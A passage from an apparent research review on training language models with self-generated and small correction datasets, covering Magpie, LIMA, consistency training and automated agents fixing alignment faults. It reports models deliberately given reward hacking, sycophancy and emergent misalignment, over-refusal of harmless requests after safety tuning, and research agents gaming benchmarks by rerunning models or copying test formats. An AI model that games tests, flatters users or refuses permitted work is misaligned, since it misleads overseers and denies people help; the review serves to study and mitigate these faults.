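| Magpie Pro, filtered, plus reasoning set | 450,000 | – | – | 63.1 |
| Meta's own training (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | over 10 million | 22.9 | 20.6 | 71.7 |

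AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a GPT model prefers the tested model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

The Pro model slightly beat Meta's on AlpacaEval 2, winning 52.1% of the time in a direct comparison. It was slightly behind on Arena-Hard, which has harder queries. The older Self-Instruct loop did far worse, even with a modern generator. A model trained on 100,000 of its examples scored 7.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 20.2% for one trained on the same number from Magpie Air. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to Self-Instruct's instructions, which kept to the patterns of the seeds.

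Meta had already trained the models that wrote the Magpie data, so the experiment measured how much of the resulting behaviour Xu and colleagues could recover and pass to an untrained model. The results therefore do not mean that 300,000 examples can replace 10 million.

Mathematics was the clearest weakness. More than half of the Pro queries are requests for information, and few are reasoning problems. Xu and colleagues therefore told the model it was an assistant for mathematics, code and reasoning, and generated another 150,000 pairs on those subjects. Adding these raised the GSM8K score from 47.9% to 63.1%. The supplement resembles a narrow fix, with the 300,000 general pairs as replay data. It caused little visible drift. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks rose, though accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.7 points.

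Safety was also weaker. The Pro model refused 80% of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's rules), compared with 93% for Meta's model. It judged everyday social conduct with 63% accuracy, compared with 94% for Meta's model. It did better on one privacy test, declining 71% of inappropriate requests, compared with 33% for Meta's model. The jailbreak result was probably weaker because fewer than 1% of the Magpie pairs contained anything potentially harmful, so training included few occasions to refuse. This is a gap in coverage rather than drift, because the base model had no established habit of refusing for training to erode.

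Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of having a different model write the responses. They kept the filtered Air queries but used responses from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an unrelated model of about the same strength. The AlpacaEval score fell from 22.7% to 15.0%, and Arena-Hard from 14.9% to 13.7%. They call the loss slight and note that the model still beat those trained on all the other public datasets they had tried. But losing a third of the AlpacaEval score is a large drop when the change was in who wrote the responses. The drop fits the evidence in the previous section that a model learns more easily from responses close to its own, although the judge may simply rate answers like Qwen's lower.

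### A thousand examples chosen by hand

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues instead used a small dataset, fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a pre-trained model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote 200 more and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. People therefore wrote essentially all of the prompts and responses, and none of the data was self-synthesised. The researchers chose diverse prompts but kept the responses to one helpful style.

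On 300 test prompts, human judges rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same 65B model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues explain this with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people.

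They tested the ingredients separately on a 7B model, with GPT-3.5 grading helpfulness from 1 to 6:

- **Diversity.** 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions gave significantly better results than 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something.
- **Quality.** Filtering Stack Exchange for good answers in a suitable style raised the score by 0.5 points at the same size.
- **Volume.** Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange set up to 16-fold brought no improvement.

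The diversity result is the least secure because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the two websites differ in more than the range of their questions. The test prompts were also not fully independent of the training prompts. One group of researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts and another wrote the 200 training prompts that the researchers wrote themselves, but the two groups had been in close contact beforehand.

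LIMA also shows that the standard sign of overfitting can be misleading. As training went on, the model became worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, but its own answers improved. Stopping at the best prediction score would have produced a worse assistant, so Zhou and colleagues chose the final version by reading its answers to 50 separate prompts.

### More of the same, or something missing

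Wang and colleagues had already found something similar with self-synthesised data. Improvement on their 252 everyday tasks almost stopped after 16,000 instructions, and improvement on the standard benchmark levelled off after only hundreds.

In Magpie, increasing the unfiltered Air set from 300,000 pairs to 3 million raised the AlpacaEval score from 22.0% to 23.0%, a gain smaller than the reported standard deviation of 1.2 points. Training on all 4 million pairs combined gave 24.5%, while training on 300,000 filtered Pro pairs gave 25.1%. Size had a larger effect within the filtered Pro set, where going from 100,000 to 300,000 pairs raised the score from 20.5% to 25.1%.

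Much of the main Pro filter's apparent benefit came from longer answers, a form of overfitting to the judge. The filter improved the raw AlpacaEval win rate by 7.3 points over the same number of unfiltered pairs, but by only 3.4 after the correction for length. A similar filter that did not favour long responses gained 2.9 points before the correction and 3.2 after it. Filtering the Air set helped even less, adding 0.7 points on AlpacaEval and losing 0.9 on Arena-Hard.

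By contrast, a few examples of something the dataset lacked could change the model's behaviour a great deal. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and the model failed in 15 of 42 replies in longer conversations. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model. Failures fell to 1 of 46 replies, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. The 30 dialogues were a narrow fix, with the original 1,000 examples as replay data. Zhou and colleagues tested each model in only ten conversations, using the same opening prompts for both, and did not check for drift. They also report that as few as six examples can decide whether a model learns to produce text with a complex structure.

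The Magpie reasoning set fits this pattern, though it was large, at 150,000 pairs. In each case the useful additions covered situations that had been rare or absent. Later open datasets such as Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 are about a thousand times larger than LIMA. This is consistent with the plateaus, which come from ratings of general helpfulness. Those ratings can level off while a model can still improve at mathematics or rare requests. LIMA gave unsafe answers to 4 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent, after training on only 13 examples of harmful or malicious requests.

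### Faults that a model passes to itself

A generator can pass on its own tendencies even when its data is varied and cleanly formatted. Wang and colleagues warn that their loop could amplify social stereotypes and that its gains may be larger on tasks common in pre-training text. They did not measure either effect, but the one-sided grammar examples show how such a bias enters the data.

*Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, would be harder to catch. A model picks up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it, such as a liking for owls from lists of numbers, so nobody could remove the trait by reading the examples. It matters whether the effect requires the generator and the trained model to share a base model, because self-synthesised data nearly always meets that condition.

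Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried to induce subliminal learning in five models. Fewer than 20% of their 25 runs produced a measurable change in preference, and they dropped subliminal learning from the study. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the runs did not test transfer through unrelated data. Their 50 training examples stated the trait directly: all of them asked for a favourite animal and gave "owl" as the answer.

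The rest of their work is much more informative about inherited faults. *Consistency training* rewards a model for giving similar answers across different samples, wordings or formats of a question. It needs few or no human labels because the model's own output supplies the target. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, asked what happens if the model already has a fault.

### How the faulty models trained on their own answers

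The experiment had three phases. First, Africa and Mani deliberately gave open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults by fine-tuning, which produced 108 faulty models:

- *Reward hacking*, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. The training examples included code that simply hard-coded the answers to known tests.
- Emergent misalignment, which they induced with risky financial advice.
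- *Spurious correlation*, in which the model judged restaurant reviews as positive because they mentioned "ambiance".
- Sycophancy, which they induced with about 20 examples on greatest common divisors. In these the user offered a correct answer and the model confirmed it.

The sycophancy set is the opposite of the narrow correction set described earlier in this report. Its examples fit both "confirm correct answers" and "confirm every answer", and the models mostly learned the second rule, agreeing with 78% of users' incorrect answers on average.

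In the second phase, each faulty model answered new prompts of the same kind, typically 500, and a consistency method turned its answers into training targets. The faulty model then trained on those targets in the third phase. Only the responses were self-generated, since the prompts came from existing datasets. Two of the seven methods use pairs of prompts, one with a biasing cue and one without, and train the model directly to treat both alike instead of fixing targets in advance.

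The table shows the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a control that used four of the models and no consistency method.

| Method | Training target | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | The sample, out of three, to which the model gives the highest probability | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
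| Diverse-Decoding | The best of three differently generated answers, as ranked by another model | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-View | The plain answer, if it agrees with an answer in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-Refinement | The model's revision of its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | One answer, preceded by the model's own score for it | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
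| Bias-augmented training | The output on the prompt without the cue | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Activation training | The internal activity on the prompt without the cue | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Control | One answer, with no scoring or selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Across all seven methods and all model sizes, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, spurious correlations in half, and sycophancy in only 25%. Results varied widely between runs. Only six results remained significant after correction for 28 comparisons. Four were reductions in reward hacking and emergent misalignment under the two cue-based methods. The other two were increases in sycophancy under Self-Confidence and activation training.

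Those four reductions may have come with a large loss of ability. Average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, was 26% after bias-augmented training and 28% after activation training, compared with about 52% after the other methods. Another breakdown of those other runs puts Mistral-7B at chance as well, which is hard to reconcile with the 52% average, so the exact loss is uncertain. Still, exploiting tests takes ability, unlike agreeing with a user, so a model that has lost most of its ability may exploit fewer tests simply because it can do less.

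### When selection amplifies a fault

Africa and Mani derive a condition for methods that draw several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned:

η(s) = P(misaligned | score = s)

If η never falls as the score rises, increasing k when choosing the best of k answers can only raise misalignment or leave it unchanged. If η never rises with the score, increasing k can only lower misalignment or leave it unchanged. This is because the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single random one, so selection moves the training data towards whatever high-scoring answers have in common.

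Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers flatter the user, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is flattering 40% of the time. If the highest-scoring of three answers is selected, the chance that it has a high score is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so it is flattering with probability 0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.55. With eight answers, the probability is almost 0.60. If 40% of the answers in each group were flattering, selection would not change the rate of flattery.

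A developer can check this before training by scoring a sample of answers and seeing whether misalignment changes with the score. When Africa and Mani did so, misalignment in most cases varied by less than 10 points from the lowest scores to the highest. Selection should therefore have had little effect, yet training often changed behaviour considerably. In a test on one Llama model with reward hacking, Self-Rewarding cut the fault by 22% with a single candidate per prompt and not at all with eight, which also suggests that selection did not cause the change.

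They conclude that the labelling step matters mainly because it shifts the whole distribution of answers, not because it picks good or bad ones for a given prompt. They define this shift as the average KL divergence between the training targets and the model's usual output. The KL in the previous section instead compares a model before and after training.

The control, which trained on a single unselected answer, supports this account for reward hacking and emergent misalignment. It reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as the consistency methods did. But Diverse-Decoding reduced reward hacking much more than the control did, so its way of generating or choosing answers must also have helped.

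Another test varied the source of the answers. On the reward-hacking model, replacing half of the self-generated targets with answers from an uncorrupted 8B model doubled the reduction, from 19.5% to 39.0%. Replacing half with answers from a stronger 70B model shrank it from 24.9% to 2.4%. The 19.5% and 24.9% figures are both for the condition with no replacement, so the gap between them gives an idea of the noise. Even allowing for that noise, the stronger model's better answers did not improve the correction in this test.

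Sycophancy is harder to explain. Because the control left it almost unchanged on average, Africa and Mani attribute its increase to scoring, selection or refinement. But the curves for sycophancy were also nearly flat, which by their own criterion rules out a strong selection effect. Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding also increased sycophancy more than the other target-writing methods, although neither chooses between candidates. Revision and self-scoring may be responsible, perhaps because they encourage praise for any text under review. The evidence from direct comparisons with the control is also weak, since only one method was significantly more sycophantic.

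### Stable faults and unstable ones

Africa and Mani's broader explanation is that consistency training strengthens whatever a model does reliably. In their experiments, sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, from guessing test cases to repeating a question to inflate a count. Pressure for samples to agree can remove a fault that appears in only some of them, but a fault that appears in every sample already satisfies the training objective.

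As evidence, they compared the answers that 8B and 70B models gave during labelling. The two sets differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This measures stability only indirectly, since it compares two models instead of one model under different wordings. The results at 70B also fit the idea. Reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, possibly because larger models exploit tests more coherently. Those runs came from only two closely related models, so the reversal is a reason for caution about scale but doesn't establish a pattern.

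The increase in sycophancy seems to conflict with *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, where similar methods reduced it. Africa and Mani reply that the earlier work used ordinary aligned models, which already answered neutral prompts soundly, whereas their own models had become sycophantic before writing the targets. This reply is incomplete, because in their example of a neutral prompt the user asks for a greatest common divisor and suggests no answer for the model to agree with. A loss of mathematical ability would also explain the result, since a model that cannot find the divisor cannot reliably correct a user's wrong answer.

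Behaviour outside the four faults also drifted. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A higher score means more harmful compliance, although one passage of the work describes the scale in reverse. The average remained low, but a developer who tested only for reward hacking would have missed the change.

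A model's earlier training strongly affects the results of training it on self-generated data. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the five target-writing methods increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points. In the instruction-tuned version, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, the average change was −0.2. Africa and Mani therefore advise correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, then retesting the model at the size that will be deployed.

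## Experiments with small correction sets

Africa and Mani advise correcting a stable fault first. A developer can do this with a narrow fix, often using only a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Such sets often work, but their side effects depend heavily on the rest of the training data, namely replay data and harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

### An early recipe for sycophancy

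*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into claims that were plainly true or false, such as "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment". A fixed template then introduced a user, for instance a 69-year-old professor at Stanford, who agreed or disagreed with the claim and asked for the model's view. The training response was a single sentence that chose "agree" or "disagree". A program assembled the prompts and responses, so the data was neither self-synthesised nor teacher-generated.

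The program chose the user's opinion at random, so true and false claims each came with users who agreed and users who disagreed. A model that always sided with the user, or always contradicted the user, would be right about half the time, so neither rule fits the data. In contrast, the rule "never concede" fits every example in the Canberra set from the start of this report.

Wei and colleagues also filtered the data separately for each model. Each model first judged 100,000 claims shown without a user's opinion, and they removed the ones it got wrong. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the right answer looks random to it, and training may teach it to guess. A 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically when trained without the filter and almost perfectly when trained with it.

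Wei and colleagues trained four of Google's Flan-PaLM models, with 8 to 540 billion parameters. On questions of politics, philosophy and research opinion, which have no right answer, the models became 4.7% to 10.0% less likely to repeat the user's view. In a second test, a professor of mathematics endorsed absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The three larger models tended to agree with the professor before training but rejected nearly all of the sums after it, although the training data contained no mathematics. The smallest model got worse and agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had only been guessing which claims were true, which would make the filter useless. The test also contained no correct sums, so a model that had learned to reject every sum would have scored perfectly.

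The mixture contained one part general instruction data, included as replay data, to five parts correction data. Without the replay data, sycophancy on the opinion questions fell furthest, but performance on the sums got worse. With longer training, sycophancy on the opinion questions slowly began to rise again after about 1,000 steps.

### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of enlarging a narrow safety set. They started with 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite the questions as commands and to write safe responses, most of them refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general instructions and trained LLaMA 7B on the mixture.

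Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model much less harmful. With 2,000, it was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless test prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. On three standard question-answering benchmarks, the model with 2,000 safety examples scored within 0.4 points of the model with none, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed this overcaution.

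The 20,000 general instructions served as replay data but did not prevent the over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the mixture had too few safe examples that looked unsafe. Replay data can preserve a model's behaviour on ordinary requests, but a request about killing weeds lies close to the boundary between answering and refusing, which the safety examples are moving, so the model needs examples from both sides of it.

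The models also overfitted to the grammatical form of the requests in the safety set. Those trained on questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful commands ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than those trained on commands.

### How A3 builds a correction set

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, automated the construction of a narrow fix, including the harmless examples and the replay data. The work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme for outside researchers. A3 is a system of AI agents that takes a single example of a fault and proceeds in five steps:

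1. **First hypothesis.** A model describes how the query in the example produced the bad behaviour. This description is the first guess at the fault's scope.
2. **More hypotheses.** An agent proposes new categories of query that might trigger the same fault, each at most two changes away from an earlier one. For the Canberra fault, one hypothesis might be that the model gives way to users who claim expertise, and another that it gives way after a third objection. The agent sees how the target model did on earlier hypotheses before it proposes the next.
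3. **Paired queries.** For each hypothesis, Anthropic's test-writing tool Bloom generates 20 harmful queries. A3 then creates 20 benign counterparts by replacing the harmful element.
4. **Splits by hypothesis.** An agent assigns about 70% of the data to training, 20% to validation and 10% to an out-of-distribution test. Training and validation queries come from the same hypotheses, while the out-of-distribution test uses different ones, so a model can't pass it just by learning how to respond to each training category.
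5. **Fine-tuning.** Another agent trains the target model, checks the results and adjusts the settings and the data mixture for the next attempt. It made 30 attempts for each fault.

Over ten rounds, A3 produced roughly 50 to 60 hypotheses and 2,000 to 2,400 queries per fault. In most of the harmful sycophancy queries, the user rejected a correct answer from the model, while in the benign ones the user corrected a wrong first answer. A model that learned never to concede would fail the benign query in each pair.

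Two features of the fifth step limit drift. One is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a d × d weight matrix W, the adapted matrix is

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. This restricts the kinds of change that training can make, but the change still applies to every prompt the model receives.

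The other is replay data, which A3 makes from a public collection of general queries. The target model answers these queries before any fine-tuning, so the responses are self-synthesised. Answers from another model would have pulled the target towards that model's style.

### Results on Qwen and Llama

Zhang and colleagues required a failure rate below 5% on the harmful queries and a loss of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks. Within those limits, the agent minimised the false-positive rate on the benign queries. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers using instructions that stated whether each query was harmful and described a good response.

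The main target was Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, a small open-weight model. On the out-of-distribution sycophancy test, it had a failure rate of 5.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.1%. The failure rate missed the 5% goal by one answer or less, because a tenth of the hypotheses yields only about 100 to 120 harmful queries.

Tests by other researchers were much harder. On an existing sycophancy benchmark, the fix reduced the rate of sycophancy from 68.0% to 42.0%. A separate fix for political bias raised the score on a neutrality benchmark from 45.7% to 70.4%. Both gains are large. However, the sycophancy rate after the fix was only 5.3% on A3's own test, which suggests some overfitting to A3's idea of sycophancy, although the two tests also differ in difficulty.

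Neither fix caused a large drop in measured capability. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell from 52.9% to 52.4% after either fix. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose by 2.0 points after the sycophancy fix and fell by 0.3 after the political one. Each of these scores has a margin of error of more than 2 points, so the tests can't establish that any loss stayed within 1%.

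Zhang and colleagues also compared A3 with a simpler method on *nesting jailbreaks*, which combine several tricks in one harmful request. They used Bloom to generate ten times as many prompts as needed, kept the 10% that drew the worst responses, and trained the model on corrected versions of those responses. The model still failed on 19% of the harmful validation queries and 12.7% of the out-of-distribution ones, and it was too defensive on 8.3% of the benign validation queries. They attribute these results to the simpler method not adapting its prompts to earlier results and not adjusting the balance of the training data. Because the method lacked both features, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

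The same approach badly damaged another model of about the same size. When Zhang and colleagues applied fixed settings tuned for Qwen, with 15% replay data, to Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 46% to 12%. Most questions on that exam have ten options, so 12% is close to guessing.

A3's agent avoided the collapse by giving 85% of the training budget to replay data. That left little for the fix, and the sycophancy failure rate fell by only a little over 2%. A narrow fix can therefore need far more general data than correction data, and the right proportion depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues recommend including the safety examples in the general training data from the start, instead of training a finished assistant further. A developer who finds the fault after training would have to repeat the training to do this.

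Zhang and colleagues had an agent choose 20 examples to place in the model's prompt. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it cannot cause lasting drift. However, the failure rate on the out-of-distribution sycophancy test was 35% with this method, compared with 5.3% after fine-tuning.

### Ten faults, with a separate search for each

A3 dealt with three faults. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten and lets AI agents control the training method as well as the data. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing methods and sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not use data from a stronger model or write the answers themselves, so a method could not succeed by copying a better-behaved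 teacher.

Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents trained a Llama model to hallucinate less. Before training, it scored 0.577 on a test of faithfulness to a source document. A rise to 0.8 would close 0.223 of the 0.423 gap to a perfect score of 1, or 53%.

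The overall score is the geometric mean, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. Suppose a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third. The ordinary average is 0.6, but the geometric mean is

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0)^(1/3) = 0

Even if the third result were 0.1, the score would be only 0.43. An agent therefore gains little from perfecting a fix on one benchmark if its result on another is unchanged.

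The best method for each fault gave the following results, with scores from Chen and colleagues. The set sizes are medians over all the methods the agents proposed for that fault.

| Fault | Target model | Median training examples | Gap closed by best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 1,000 | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 430–470 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen3.5-2B | 1,490 | 79% |
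| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 900 | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 300 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 350 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 430–470 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 2,010 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 430–470 | 26% |

For most faults, the winner was the best of 150 or more attempts, so luck inflates these scores, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The held-out results are better evidence because they come from benchmarks that the agents never saw. On these, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. Some of these benchmarks differed from the originals much more than others. The prompt injection benchmark moved to a new setting in which the model uses tools, while the power seeking benchmark only used new games from the same collection.

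Another test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the target model to provoke a fault. Models trained with the selected methods were safer than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length.

The Petri results also suggest that improvement on the benchmarks may stop being useful after a certain point. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the benchmark rankings scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. The winning method's extra progress on the benchmarks brought no visible gain in the audit. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two faults, so it is unclear whether the benefit really levels off.

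### What the fixes cost

Chen and colleagues tested models on knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following precise instructions (IFEval). They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the untrained model's. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so the intervals were wide and a method could lose roughly 11 points without being rejected.

IFEval scores fell with the winning methods for all ten faults, and by between 9.5 and 12.0 points for five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination). None of the drops was significant on its own, but if there were no real effect and the results were independent, the probability of ten drops out of ten would be about one in a thousand. The results weren't fully independent, because every run used the same test questions and several used the same model. Even so, these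 narrow fixes most likely made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

The best method for reducing deception came from an agent that trained Gemma-2-2B to keep to what it believed when the prompt contained pressure or a false statement. The agent foresaw that if the model learned to ignore any text attached to a question, it would also ignore legitimate requests to answer in a certain format, so it added examples in which the right response was to follow such a request.

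It also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true. One prompt might state that the capital of Australia is Sydney and ask the model to continue truthfully, while its partner would state that the capital is Canberra. The model had to correct the first and accept the second, and nothing else in the prompts indicated which response to give. The prompts came from a public dataset, fixed lists of facts and templates. Gemma itself wrote the answers, except for a short fixed phrase that introduced each correction.

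Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, 74% used the target model's own output, 55% used closely matched pairs, and 63% used replay data or a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. Programs and templates supplied some of the data in 94% of methods, so the agents relied on self-synthesised responses much more than on self-synthesised prompts.

For seven of the ten faults, the size of the training set had almost no correlation with the score. Power seeking was the clearest exception, where the lowest-scoring tenth of methods used 286 examples on average and the highest-scoring tenth used 530. The best method for deception used 2,000 to 2,600 examples, several times the median for that fault. Because the methods also differed in other ways, these comparisons don't show how more data would affect any one method.

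### Optimising for a single test

A score based on several benchmarks turned out to be essential. When Chen and colleagues ran one team of agents on prompt injection with a single benchmark as the target, the team's best method overfit almost entirely to that benchmark. It closed 70.9% of the gap there, but on the two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

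They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each with its own benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the three unseen scores was close to zero for all three winners.

The jailbreak teams' results include a more recent example of over-refusal. A safety gate rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst cases, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A model that refuses nearly everything scores well on a test made only of harmful requests, so a developer who measures only harmful compliance will tend to select the models with the worst over-refusal.

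A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of those ten methods reached the top three for any fault, but one of the reruns did.

### Two later tests of the sycophancy recipe

Both 2026 studies returned to the 2023 recipe, with different results. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct on the original data, using the replay mixture and settings that had worked best for A3. The model became more sycophantic on A3's tests and did worse on the external benchmark. Chen and colleagues report that 98% of their agents' methods for sycophancy followed the recipe's general idea, and that the best of these methods improved the model.

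However, the agents replaced the fixed "agree" or "disagree" responses with non-sycophantic answers from the target model. This may matter a lot, because training on one-line verdicts about film reviews gives a model no practice at defending an answer in conversation, and A3's tests consisted mostly of such conversations.

The failure has other possible explanations. The settings had been tuned for A3's data, and the original recipe depends on a filter that must be rerun for each model. Even with the filter, Wei and colleagues saw their smallest model get worse. The failure is therefore evidence against reusing the old dataset, but weaker evidence against the idea behind it, which is to make the user's opinion independent of the truth.

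Even with the changes, sycophancy had the lowest score of the ten faults, partly because the benchmarks measure different things. When Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to plain SFT, the best methods closed about 40% of the gap on a test of flattering feedback but only 1% to 2% on a set of personal conflicts in which the user may be in the wrong. A3's improvement from 68% to 42% on its external benchmark closes 38% of the gap to zero. A developer who saw only results like the 40% and 38% would think the fix was much more general than it was.

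### Using the model as its own teacher

Chen and colleagues found that a change in the training objective helped more than any change in the data. With SFT alone, the agents closed at most 4.5% of the sycophancy gap when they could construct any data, and 6.0% when they had to use public data unchanged. Adding self-distillation raised the result to 18.7%, compared with 26.4% when the agents could use any method.

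*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines self-distillation as training in which the teacher is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. To fix sycophancy, the teacher can be the model answering the question without seeing the user's opinion. Suppose it then gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 10%, but adding the user's opinion changes these to 30% and 70%. SFT on the answer "Canberra" pushes its probability towards 100%. A KL term that compares the whole distribution with the teacher's pushes it only to 90%, which removes the influence of the user's opinion while keeping the model's original uncertainty.

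The best unrestricted method also improved the teacher, by shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with sycophancy. It then trained the normal model to match the shifted model. This avoids a weakness that Africa and Mani identified, in which a sycophantic model trains on its own sycophantic answers.

Chen and colleagues ran each of these conditions once, on one fault in one small model, and compared them only on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, and it does not show which method causes less drift.

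There are separate reasons to expect self-distillation to reduce forgetting. Replay needs examples of what the model should retain, and *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* notes that the original training data may be unavailable. A3 instead uses the target model's own answers to public prompts. SDFT needs no separate replay set. The model acts as the teacher when it is shown a demonstration of the desired behaviour, and as the student when it is not. The student generates the responses used for training, so it learns from text close to what it would already write.

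*MixSD* (2026) puts the underlying hypothesis in measurable form. It takes the average of

−log p(next token)

over all the tokens in the training responses, where p is the probability that the original model gives each token. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.05 contributes 3.0. The hypothesis is that responses with a high average cause more forgetting. A developer could calculate this number before training, and it fits the link between KL divergence and forgetting. But it covers only the training responses, so it can't reveal an effect such as over-refusal on prompts that the dataset leaves out.

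An earlier experiment in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* gives some direct support. Self-synthesised responses raised Gemma-2-2B's rate of avoiding sycophancy from 48.9% to about 62% with almost no change on MMLU, while older responses from another model damaged its capabilities. This summary comes from a researcher's proposal that Chen and colleagues reprint.

### Ten faults in one small set

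Fixing one fault can worsen another, so a developer who fixes ten faults one at a time might spend much of the time repairing earlier fixes. Chen and colleagues therefore also had agents address ten faults together, and used Petri audits to measure the results.

On two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, fixing one fault rarely worsened another. In the 32B run, 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten measures, and significant losses on any of them were very rare. Fixing the faults conflicted mainly with helpfulness. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but failed the over-refusal check, as did every submission that scored between the two. In the 72B run, all 12 submissions that outscored the winner also refused too much.

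One test used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some supervised training with alignment data, but not most of the alignment training that Anthropic gave the released model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, could change only the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That dataset had only about 2,400 examples, which came from simple templates and public datasets, while Llama 2-Chat's training used over 1.4 million human preference comparisons.

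The comparison makes the small set look better than it is, for two reasons. The agent chose its winner with the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the 65% partly reflects selection. Anthropic's production training presumably had many aims that the audit did not measure, so a model can come within 7 points of the released version on ten faults and still be much further behind in other respects.

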